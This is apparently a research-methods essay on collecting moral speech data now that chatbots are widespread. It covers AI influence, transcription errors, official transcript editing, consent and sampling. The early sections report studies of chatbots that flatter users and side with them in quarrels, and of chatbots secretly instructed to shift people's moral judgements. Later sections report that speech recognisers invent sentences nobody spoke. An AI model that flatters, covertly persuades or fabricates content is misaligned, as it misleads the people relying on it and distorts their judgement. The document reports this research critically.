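None of this shows that anyone's values have changed. A man who starts saying "meticulous" may hold the same views on lying, debt and duty that he held in 2021. A chatbot could also persuade him that a debt to his brother no longer matters without changing his vocabulary. Neither podcast study measured moral judgement, although Anderson and colleagues worry that ethical tendencies could spread to people in the same way as words.

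A researcher could run the synthetic control on moral words such as "dignity" or "harm". But a clear rise in their use could mean only that people were discussing different subjects, or using new words for judgements they already held. To find out whether moral judgements change, the researcher would need to ask people to make them.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to make them more lenient if their rating was above five and stricter if it was below. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who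 returned. When it argued for strictness, as it did with 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for cases participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot. Their views on punishment changed little and inconsistently.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. The neutral cases are a poor check for this drift because their average ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the drift out. They also say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation.

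The researchers had told the chatbot which way to influence people, as in the earlier experiment with rule-minded and consequence-minded chatbots. But most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel get its default response.

Chatbots often flatter their users by default. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was less flattering. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the more flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less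 willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

This is closer to everyday use, and it should concern anyone who collects accounts of personal conflicts. A participant who has discussed the quarrel with a chatbot may arrive more certain of being right than they were before. But the experiment compared two chatbots, so it can't separate how much the flattering one raised people's confidence from how much the other lowered it. Cheng and colleagues also measured the effect only immediately after the conversation.

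AI writing assistants can also shift their users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found this with an assistant biased towards one side of a debate about social media. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two newer experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people. Biased suggestions appeared as participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Participants' views moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale towards the position the suggestions supported. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. Warning participants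 about the bias made no difference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It found that people writing with an AI writing assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. If so, someone who drafts a speech with AI, throws the draft away and speaks without notes may still be choosing among the chatbot's ideas. The newer experiments did not follow participants for weeks, so how long the shift lasts is unknown.

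The evidence on how long AI's influence lasts is better for political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them, in conversations that averaged about nine minutes. In the first of the three experiments, GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of that effect remained a month later, which would leave a shift of about four points.

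It isn't clear that these people changed their values. The models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence, and telling them to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. A person can stop supporting a policy because they now believe it will fail, yet keep the same moral priorities, like the student in the MIT assembly who changed their vote on divestment. The new belief may also be false, since the methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate.

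### Contamination or ordinary cultural change

People have always picked up words and opinions from outside sources such as novels, and researchers don't discard interviews for that reason. Some researchers think chatbots are another such source. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that AI changes the mix of expressions people encounter, but people still choose which ones to use. The decline of "delve" supports this, because speakers seem to have dropped the word once they associated it with AI. Anderson and colleagues compare the rise of "delve" with those of "touch base" and "dude", which spread from offices and youth culture without language models.

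Yakura and colleagues agree that AI has joined the ordinary processes of cultural change, but this worries them because a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people in much the same style, whereas books and friends influence people in many different ways. In the team's computer simulation, a single well-connected source spread its preferred word even to network members who had no direct contact with it. According to Fortune (2025), linguists also fear that AI text is reducing the quirks and regional differences that make language interesting.

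Chatbots, like television, reach millions of people from a few sources. For a researcher, the main difference is that television was public. If half a town used the same phrase about a strike in 1984, a historian can look for the broadcast it came from. Chatbot conversations are private and vary each time, so a shared phrase may have no traceable source.

The case for calling this influence contamination is strongest when the speech is meant to train new models. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor" against model collapse. That is true in principle, but the measured effect on speech is tiny compared with the amount of AI text on the web. Even after the rise, the 20 words in the smaller study made up about one in every 4,500 spoken words. Arguments borrowed from AI could matter more, but word counts don't measure them.

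Chatbot influence can also mislead a researcher who treats agreement between speakers as evidence that they reached a moral conclusion independently. Suppose that 30 out of 100 residents defend the night shelter on the grounds that breaking a promise is worst when the other side can't sue. If they all got this argument from the same chatbot, 30 people do hold the view, but they didn't arrive at it independently. A popular newspaper column would create the same problem, but a researcher could find the column more easily.

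### Comparing light and heavy users

AI's influence can't be removed from a recording, so the best response is to measure each speaker's exposure. Collectors can extend the question about chatbots at the end of a session to cover how often people use one, which one, whether they ask it for advice or only for help with writing, and whether they have discussed the subject of the interview with it. Parliamentary transcripts and court files won't contain this information, which is a good reason for collectors to run some sessions of their own.

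Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who hardly use chatbots is difficult because the two groups differ in many other ways. A Pew survey in early 2025 found that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. About half of people with a university degree had used it, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Use has grown since then, but age and education probably still matter. Use for personal matters is also common among the young. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

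These differences can look like AI influence. Suppose that 60% of younger residents and 30% of older ones think closing the shelter is wrong, and that chatbots have no effect on anyone. If 80 of 100 heavy chatbot users are young, 54 of the 100 will think the closure is wrong. If 30 of 100 light users are young, 39 will. The 15-point gap comes entirely from age, and it disappears when the researcher compares heavy and light users of the same age.

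Comparing heavy and light AI users of similar age and education removes only some of the other differences between them. Light users may still distrust technology, work away from a screen, or have friends they would rather ask. People's moral views can also affect their AI use, because someone who is torn about a moral question has more reason to ask a chatbot about it. Light users are also exposed to AI's influence indirectly, since they talk to heavy users and read what they write, so comparing the two groups can miss influence that has already reached both.

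A better study would follow the same people over time, as Anderson and colleagues recommend for vocabulary, and record both what they say and how they use AI. If somebody's reasons change after they start asking a chatbot for advice, their age and schooling can't explain the change, though other events in their life could. A randomised version would interview volunteers twice and, between the interviews, ask half of them to discuss the subject with an ordinary chatbot and the other half with a friend. The chatbot would have no instructions to persuade, so the result would be better evidence of everyday influence than most of the experiments above.

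A cheaper precaution is to put the interview questions to several popular chatbots, a few times each, during the same week as the fieldwork and keep the dated answers. If heavy users give the chatbots' reasons much more often than similar light users do, influence is a plausible explanation. If both groups give them equally often, the chatbots may be repeating what people already say. The answers have to be saved at the time because companies replace their models within months, and later models will be little help in interpreting the interviews.

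Dropping heavy AI users would be a mistake in most studies, because it would remove many of the young and the educated and make the sample less representative of the public. Labelling each speaker's AI use keeps these people in the sample and lets researchers who need speech with the least AI influence select it later.

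## Recording and transcribing speech

Several people and programs may handle a sentence between the microphone and the dataset, and each can change it. Suppose Colin Marsh, who lives opposite the night shelter, speaks at the council's next meeting. He hesitates, stops for six seconds and revises his opinion while speaking.

| Stage | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Spoken words, verbatim | "I want it shut. Well, I did. I— [six seconds] It's not right, is it, that lad out there wi' no shoes on, and I'm— we're all sat indoors saying he's the nuisance." |
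| Speech recognition | "I want it shut. Well, I did. I'm frightened of him. It's not right, is it, that lad out there with new shoes on, and we're all sat indoors saying he's the nuisance." |
| Human correction | "I want it shut. Well, I did. It's not right, is it, that lad out there with no shoes on, and I'm, we're all sat indoors saying he's the nuisance." |
| Editing for readability | "I did want it shut. It is not right that that lad is out there with no shoes on and we are all sitting indoors saying he is the nuisance." |
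| AI clean-up | "My view of the closure has changed. It is unfair to blame a vulnerable person while the rest of us are comfortable at home." |
| Summary | "Residents expressed mixed views about the shelter." |

The speech recognition software has filled the pause with a fear Marsh never expressed, and it has turned "no shoes" into "new shoes", which removes his reason for sympathy. Someone who only reads the draft may miss both errors because the text makes sense, but correcting it against the audio will catch them.

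The readable version is accurate, but it leaves out "I'm—", where Marsh started to accuse himself before spreading the blame to the whole street. It also omits "is it", which he used to ask his neighbours to agree. The AI clean-up changes more, replacing the shoes with "vulnerable" and "unfair", moral labels he didn't use. A French translator also has to decide whether "not right" means unfair (*pas juste*) or wrong (*pas bien*), so a study that counts appeals to fairness would be counting the translator's decision.

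A researcher who only wants to know how many residents oppose the closure could use the readable version. Most hesitations have no moral content, but once an editor has removed them all, nobody can tell which ones had any.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Older speech recognition software misheard words, often producing obvious nonsense. Newer programs can also produce fluent sentences that are not in the audio. Researchers have studied this most closely in Whisper, a free program from OpenAI. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through it. AphasiaBank is a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example by adding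 violence or false associations.

Even a 1% rate of invention could affect most 45-minute interviews. Whisper processes audio in stretches of up to 30 seconds, so an interview of that length has about 90. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one in the interview would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The true figure for fluent speakers may well be lower. But *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 complete conversations. In one, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much" to a woman's description of her mother's death.

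Koenecke and colleagues also found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People often pause before they admit something or change their minds, so the risk may be highest in the passages a collector of moral speech most wants.

Later tests have used audio with no speech in it, where the correct transcript is empty. A 2025 test described in the same paper found that Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of clips, and reduced it to 27.33% by adjusting the program's internal activity. Other recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM*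 (2026) reports that, on its own test set, four of them produced text for between 25% and 36% of files that should have yielded none, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. These figures are for noise and silence, so they are a poor guide to how often the programs invent sentences during ordinary conversation.

Transcribing the audio again with a second program is only a partial check, because developers have trained some recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's output. Human transcribers make mistakes too. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) compared two hand-corrected transcripts of the same American telephone conversations and found that they differed in about 5% of words, including words that one transcriber had missed or added.

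### Speakers the software mishears more often

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020 a team led by Koenecke tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

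Those systems are now out of date, but other studies have also found the gap. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews several of them. In one from the Pacific Northwest, error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. In another, systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Software also mishandles the "be" that African American English uses for habitual actions. As an accusation, "They be locking that door" means that they do it regularly. If the software drops "be", the accusation could be about a single evening.

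If transcription software makes more errors for one group than another, it can bias the results even when the sample is balanced. Suppose a researcher interviews 100 Black and 100 white residents about a closure, and 40 in each group call it a broken promise. If the software recognises the word "promise" 65% of the time for Black residents and 81% for white residents, a keyword search will find it in 26 interviews with Black residents and 32 with white residents. The researcher may conclude that Black residents care less about promises, when the only difference is in how well the software recognised their speech. Weighting their interviews more heavily won't help, because it gives the errors more weight too. Discarding the worst transcripts would make the bias worse, because it would remove more Black residents than white ones.

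### What official reports leave out

Parliamentary reports have editors, so invented sentences are less likely to survive, but the editors deliberately change the wording. The UK's Hansard describes itself as "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. British Columbia's legislature follows the same tradition and publishes its rules in *Hansard Publications and Guidelines for Corrections by Members* (2024). Its editors may make small grammatical fixes and remove "repetitions, false starts, and self-corrections". They would probably cut Marsh's "I'm—". Members can report misheard words, but they may not polish or rewrite their speeches.

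Under the rules, editors may correct an obvious slip unless it led to discussion in the House. Jack Homer, the editor of the Commons Hansard, described a similar practice in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023). If a member says a constituent turns 100 tomorrow and the birthday is the day after, Hansard can correct it silently. If a minister has already answered the question as the member asked it, Hansard leaves the slip alone. This helps a collector because the exchanges between members that are best insulated from AI drafting also have some protection from editing.

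Other parliaments edit more heavily. Finnish editors replace spoken forms with written ones, changing *me mennään* ("we go") to *me menemme*, for example, according to *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (2022). Danish editors also correct factual errors and add context to clarify the speaker's intention, according to *FT Speech* (2020). In a 1992 article that Eagles summarises, the linguist Stef Slembrouck showed that Hansard's editors removed colloquial and regional expressions. A study of how class or region affects moral language would find smaller differences in such a report than in the speeches as delivered.

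Transcripts omit some remarks entirely. In *Unfit for Hansard?*, Feldman (2025) quotes a Commons Speaker who ordered in 2008 that two remarks made while seated "be removed from the permanent record". Such heckles are often insults, which are moral judgements.

Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, transcripts of chamber speeches should be readable, while transcripts of committee witnesses should mostly keep their exact words, even when these are confusing or ungrammatical. Australia's committee transcripts are therefore a better source than its debates for research on wording.

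Some parliaments now use AI to transcribe speech. Chile's Chamber of Deputies transcribes sessions with Whisper, and Angola's National Assembly has a local system that processes an hour of audio in ten minutes, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's guide *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025). The guide recommends that trained editors check each draft against the audio and that a senior editor then repeat the check. In Britain, speech recognition supported Hansard's transcription by November 2025, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025).

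The next step may be AI that edits as well as transcribes. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, said Hansard would try out AI transcripts in House style that autumn, with "light-touch intelligent editing", starting with select committees. Anyone collecting committee evidence would need to know which transcripts the trial covers. Changing the editing method would also make older transcripts a worse baseline for an AI-text detector.

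### Who makes a court transcript

In many American courtrooms, a certified reporter records speech on a shorthand machine. In England and Wales, contractors produce the transcripts of Crown Court proceedings, and victims have had to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. In April 2026 the ministry announced a study of whether its own program, Justice Transcribe, is accurate enough to produce these transcripts. It had already tried transcription software with judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber and called early findings "encouraging", the Law Gazette reports.

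American courts are also moving towards recordings, partly because they lack reporters. In August 2026 California's Supreme Court ruled that courts must allow electronic recording when no certified reporter is available, according to CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026). The US Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026* would set up a 15-member task force to study AI transcription, including whether it alters the words of people with a speech impediment, accent or dialect. The National Court Reporters Association supports the bill. Its president told FedScoop that an automated system being tested at her local courthouse in Kansas had already suffered outages. Her members' jobs are at stake, but an outage can also force a witness to describe a distressing event twice.

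A court in Fairfax County, Virginia, gives parties unchecked machine transcripts for information. In May 2026 it refused to give a writer the machine transcript of a child custody trial. *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the order, in which the judge said he had reviewed the transcript and found it "replete with errors, omissions, and other inaccuracies". He gave no error rate, so the order can't show how inaccurate such transcripts generally are. A collector who obtains one could use it to find the relevant passages and then pay for a certified transcript of only those.

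### Speakers missing from summaries

AI summaries of debates are appealing because few people have time to read the full record. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) of University College Dublin tested how such summaries represent individual speakers. They used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Five language models summarised each debate by four methods, once from the original languages and once from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

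The researchers then had another model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and measured how closely this matched the person's speech. Three experts checked 30 of the extractions and judged 96% accurate. The researchers scored speakers separately because the usual scoring overlooks misattribution. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 on the usual scoring, while a fair paraphrase scored 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately gave the swapped summary 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

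When a model summarised a whole debate at once, it generally represented people who spoke in the middle worst. Two small models often left them out entirely. The effect was weakest for GPT-5, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that model showed it. Telling models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the effect considerably, but two other biases remained. Summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, and several models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, included more of what left-of-centre parties had said.

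The language gap appeared even when the models worked from official translations, so some meaning may have been lost before any AI was involved. Lerner and Yvon also found bias in AI translation. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, they report that European Parliament speeches by the main parties of left and right were translated better than those by outsider parties. A collection built from translated summaries could therefore lose unusual moral positions in both the translation and the summarizing.

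A summary also can't include people nobody recorded. Panoramic, an AI search tool for the French citizens' convention on the end of life, answers a question by finding 30 to 50 relevant passages and summarising them. Hélène Landemore, from the convention's governance committee, complained to Democracy Technologies that the tool mostly repeated the experts, because the cameras had filmed them. As far as she could tell, nobody had recorded the citizens' small groups. Someone who asked it what the citizens thought about euthanasia might get a fluent answer drawn largely from doctors and lawyers.

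### A transcription procedure

A collector who makes the recordings can prevent most of these problems:

1. **Keep the original audio.** Store an untouched copy and work from another. The Law Society of England and Wales asked for the same safeguard in the courts, the New Law Journal reports, so that people can check accuracy. Give every speaker an equally good microphone, because a poor recording adds errors of its own.
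2. **Transcribe verbatim, by written rules.** The guidelines in *MockConf* (2025), a study of student interpreters, are a good model. They tell transcribers to keep grammatical mistakes, repetitions and stutters, mark hesitations with a symbol and show longer delays with three dots. For moral speech, it is worth adding the length of long pauses.
3. **Forbid generative rewriting.** Speech recognition can supply a first draft, but turn off any feature that removes filler words, improves style, translates or summarises. If a translation is necessary, keep it beside the original.
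4. **Correct the draft while listening.** The IPU warns that AI drafts can contain inventions that look correct, so proofreading without the audio is not enough. Check long pauses with particular care.
5. **Check a random sample by ear.** A second person, preferably one who knows the dialect, transcribes randomly chosen minutes without seeing the draft. If 60 such minutes contain no invented sentence, the true share of minutes with one is probably below 5%. Do this separately for each main group of speakers and publish the error rates.
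6. **Log every tool and version.** Record the program, its settings, the date and who made the corrections, and save the uncorrected draft. If a fault in one version comes to light later, the log shows which interviews need another look.

Careful transcription often takes four hours or more for each hour of speech. A collector without time to do this for every recording could correct only the passages with moral content. They should choose those passages by listening, because a keyword search of the automatic draft would miss more passages from speakers the software mishears.

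### Consent, licences and AI training

A consent form should list research use, archiving, publication and AI training as separate choices, because people who agree to an interview may not agree to every use of the transcript. It should also name any outside transcription service and describe what that service may do with the audio. Collectors can avoid using an outside service by running transcription software on their own computers.

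Removing names often isn't enough to hide who is speaking. Everyone on Marsh's street would recognise the story about the barefoot lad even if the researcher changed his name. David Mas, who works on Panoramic, told Democracy Technologies that participants address each other by name and that a person's phrasing can identify them. He was therefore considering anonymous summaries of small-group discussions, while Landemore asked about publishing the raw exchanges with the names removed. A summary protects people better but discards their wording, which a collector of moral speech needs.

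Parliamentary text is the easiest to reuse. Westminster Brief, for example, republishes Hansard on its *Hansard BETA* site under the Open Parliament Licence. It adds AI-generated theme tags and tells readers to verify them. Anyone copying text from such a site should leave out the tags and check the terms for video separately.

Courts are much stricter. In England and Wales, recording a hearing without permission is contempt of court, so collectors depend on official transcripts. The Ministry of Justice has promised free transcripts of sentencing remarks from spring 2027, but these are for victims, not researchers. In Los Angeles, people in certain cases can now request the official audio of their own hearing if it had no official reporter and they can't afford a private one (Dangelantonio, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, 2026). This doesn't give researchers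 a right to the audio. Permission to hold court data also comes with conditions. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Courtsdesk, a company licensed to hold such data, had clearly breached its licence (Parallel Parliament, *Court Reporting Data Debate*, 2026).

Publishing a transcript on the open web also lets crawlers copy it for AI training. A licence that forbids training is hard to enforce because the collector may never learn of a breach. Taking the page down won't remove the text from models already trained on it. If a participant withdraws consent a year later, the collector can delete only their own copy.

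The alternative is an archive that releases transcripts only to researchers who sign an agreement. The agreement should forbid pasting them into commercial chatbots, since the text could reach a developer that way too. Restricting access makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. A reasonable compromise is to publish the questions, the transcription rules, the error rates and a few excerpts whose speakers have consented, and keep the rest in the archive.

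## Sampling speakers and combining sources

An accurate transcript shows what one person said on one occasion. To conclude anything about other people, a collector first has to decide whom the speakers should represent and which kind of moral expression to collect. In the night shelter dispute, the target population could be the town's adults, the people who sleep in the shelter, or the councillors who will vote. A lottery of home addresses can represent most of the town, but it leaves out the shelter's residents, who have no home address.

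### One speaker in four roles

A person may also judge the same matter differently depending on the occasion. Colin Marsh, the neighbour who shouted at a young man on his wall, might say any of the following.

| Kind of moral expression | What Marsh might say | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday judgement | To his wife at breakfast: "He was at it again last night. He wants locking up, that lad." | Daily life, or an interview about a recent night |
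| Considered view | After a weekend of discussion: "Keep it open, but pay for somebody on the door." | A citizens' assembly |
| Public justification | As spokesman for his street: "We've had our two winters. It's another ward's turn." | A council or parliamentary debate |
| Plea | To a magistrate, if the shouting had led to a charge: "I'd not slept. I'm not like that." | A courtroom |

Marsh could be sincere in all four. A researcher who compared breakfast remarks from 2019 with assembly speeches from 2026 might conclude that the town had become kinder, even though only the occasion had changed.

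There is some evidence that audiences affect moral speech. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which right-leaning Reddit users tended to moralise more among political allies, while left-leaning users' moralising changed little. Interviews also affect moral speech. *On ‘doing being moral’ in the research interview* (2025) describes interviewees who fit their moral stories to the interview and tie them to supposedly timeless truths.

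*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* points out that moral psychologists usually ask about hypothetical cases, often extreme ones such as murder or incest, and so risk neglecting the ordinary problems people face. Researchers who want everyday judgements should ask people about problems from their own recent lives.

### Weighting an unbalanced assembly

Suppose 60 of an assembly's 100 members are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. The researcher can correct for this by weighting each member by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the assembly. Each graduate then counts as 35/60, or 0.583, and each non-graduate as 65/40, or 1.625. If 42 of the graduates and 16 of the non-graduates think closing the shelter is wrong, the raw figure is 58%. The weighted figure is (42 × 0.583) + (16 × 1.625), or about 50.5%.

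This correction costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on 40 people. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision as the actual sample. For weighted data it is roughly:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 126, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 126, or about 79.

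That still assumes the members reached their opinions independently, which is unlikely if they spent the weekend talking at tables of eight. If the correlation between opinions at the same table is 0.1, the researcher divides the effective sample size by 1 + (7 × 0.1), or 1.7, which leaves about 47. The margin of error on a result near 50% is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent members. Recording opinions before the tables start talking avoids most of this second loss of precision, provided the organisers seat people at random.

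Recording more speech from the same people doesn't make up for having few speakers. All the speaking turns in the MIT assembly came from 19 students, and the researchers would have learned little about the rest of the university from another thousand turns by the same students.

Weighting works less well as the imbalance grows. With only 10 non-graduates among the 100, each would count as 6.5 people, and the effective sample size would fall to 23 even before the correction for tables. Weighting also assumes that the non-graduates who came think like those who stayed at home, and the assembly provides no way to test this.

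Weighting can't recover a view that nobody voiced. No weight could have made up for the absence of severely disabled people from the English jury's vote on assisted dying, because they cast no votes to weight. Weighting also can't recover the reason that matters most to a member if she attends but never mentions it. The remedy is to recruit more people from a small group than its share of the population requires, then give them less weight when calculating percentages. This makes the percentages slightly less precise but keeps the group's reasons in the collection.

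### How much ordinary talk is moral

People greatly overestimate how often they talk about morality. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports that 581 people estimated, on average, that 21.5% of their conversations touched on it. Recordings came from 542 other people, who had carried a phone app that switched on briefly at intervals through the day. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcribed snippets and labelled 4.7% as moral. In a third study, a program found moral content in 2.2% of private Facebook posts.

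The 4.7% is a rough figure. The speakers were all in the United States and came from four unrelated studies, which had recruited participants in a meditation course, breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults, and older people. The labels are also debatable. One snippet labelled as moral, in the care category, begins "I love you too sweet pea", which isn't a judgement of anything. But *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* includes reproaches, complaints and gossip among the forms of moral communication, and many of these contain nothing an annotator would recognise as moral out of context, such as "Third time this week" used as a serious accusation.

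The annotators' agreement score of 0.80 is also weaker evidence of reliable labelling than it looks. On the scale that Atari and colleagues used, it means two annotators gave the same label about 90% of the time. Two people who each labelled a random 5% of the snippets as moral would agree about as often, because they would both leave most snippets unlabelled.

A rough figure is enough for planning, though. A collector who wants 1,000 moral passages from everyday life would need about 21,300 snippets containing talk (1,000 / 0.047). At 30 seconds each, that is 177 hours of audio, or over 530 hours if only a third of the recorded snippets contain talk. If the moral part of each snippet lasts 10 seconds, the 1,000 passages add up to less than three hours of moral speech.

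Choosing the subject is far more efficient. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online discussion about social groups, marks between 49% and 74% of its material as moralised, depending on the group discussed. It uses a broader definition than Atari and colleagues, and people write differently from how they speak, so these percentages don't carry over to interviews. But even if only a quarter of the half-minute passages in interviews about the shelter contained a moral judgement, collecting 1,000 moral passages would take about 33 hours of interviews, or 44 interviews of 45 minutes. However, a collection about a chosen subject can't show which subjects people moralise about when nobody asks.

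### Finding the moral passages

The easiest way to find moral passages is to search for words on a list, such as "fair", "duty" or "betray". Many lists follow Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These lists can easily mislabel everyday speech. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* notes that parents often tell children something is dirty without expressing any explicit moral concern, although "dirty" belongs under purity.

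Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, measured how often a word search returns passages that are not moralising. They searched German texts with a list of about 3,000 words, and annotators read 11,503 matching passages. Only 21.2% were moralising, which the paper defines as using a moral value to support a demand. The share was 36.1% in parliamentary debates, 32.5% in newspaper interviews and 12.1% in newspaper reports of court cases. In most of the other passages the words were descriptive, as when an article reports that researchers have collected data on child poverty.

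The 21.2% figure probably understates somewhat how well the word list works. In one part of the corpus, three experts reread the passages that annotators had first labelled neutral, and 45% of passages in that part ended up labelled moralising, compared with 18% elsewhere. The definition is also narrow, since it leaves out speech that blames a neighbour without demanding anything. But even in the part with expert rereading, more than half of the matches were not moralising.

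Becker and colleagues began by searching for particular words, so their corpus can't show how many moral passages contain none of those words. For example, few word lists would match Marsh's remark about seeing that the lad had no shoes on.

Different methods of measuring moral language also give conflicting results. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, applied six methods, from word lists to trained language models, to 810 manifestos, and the scores barely correlated. Some methods gave opposite results on whether a party's position on cultural issues predicts its moral language. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Moral reckoning*, compared several dictionary-based measures with trained readers' judgements of German manifestos, and none of the measures reproduced the trends the readers found.

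Programs that consider the whole passage do better, but not well enough to use unsupervised. The best language models that Becker and colleagues tested were right about 80% of the time. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), a program trained to tell whether a sentence expresses any value reached an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly with the share of value-expressing sentences found, and 1 is perfect.) Recognising particular values is harder. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), general-purpose language models missed 58% to 90% of the cases of loyalty and sanctity, and smaller models trained for the task did better. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

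Accuracy in a test is also a poor guide to how a program will perform where moral speech is rare. Suppose a program catches 80% of moral passages and wrongly picks out 20% of the others. In 1,000 snippets of everyday talk, 47 are moral. The program will find about 38 of them, along with 191 that aren't moral, so five out of six of its selections will be wrong. In interviews where half the passages are moral, only one in five will be wrong.

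For a collection of up to about 100 hours, it is best to have two people read everything. For a larger one, a program can make a generous first selection, and people can then check that selection and a random sample of the rejected passages. If 10 of 500 sampled passages contain moral speech, then so do about 2% of all the rejected passages, or roughly 400 out of 20,000.

Annotators need a written definition of moralising, with examples. When five people labelled the same 150 passages for Becker and colleagues, students called 23% to 24% of them moralising, while more experienced annotators averaged 38%. The language models averaged 59%. Changing annotators halfway through a project could therefore look like a change in how often speakers moralise.

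### Hours, languages and countries

Parliaments have by far the most recorded speech. *EuroSpeech* (Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) matches about 78,000 hours of audio to transcripts from 22 European parliaments, with 860 hours for Bosnia and Herzegovina and 7,485 for Croatia at the extremes. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) contains 65,000 hours in 76 languages. Most of it is parliamentary, but it also includes broadcasts and audiobooks, which anyone collecting new moral data would have to remove.

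| Setting | Material available | Languages and countries |
|---|---|---|
| Parliaments | Tens of thousands of hours, before removing older sessions | Dozens of languages, with Europe best covered |
| Courts | Mostly transcripts obtained case by case | Depends on each country's rules of access |
| Assemblies | More than 1,000 assemblies so far, but few recordings of table talk | Wherever organisers recorded and will share |
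| Interviews and focus groups | Whatever the collector records; the 24 fertility interviews in Queensland came to 18 hours | Any language for which there is an interviewer |

Neither parliamentary total consists only of fresh data. WorldSpeech gives the date of each session, so a collector can drop everything before December 2022.

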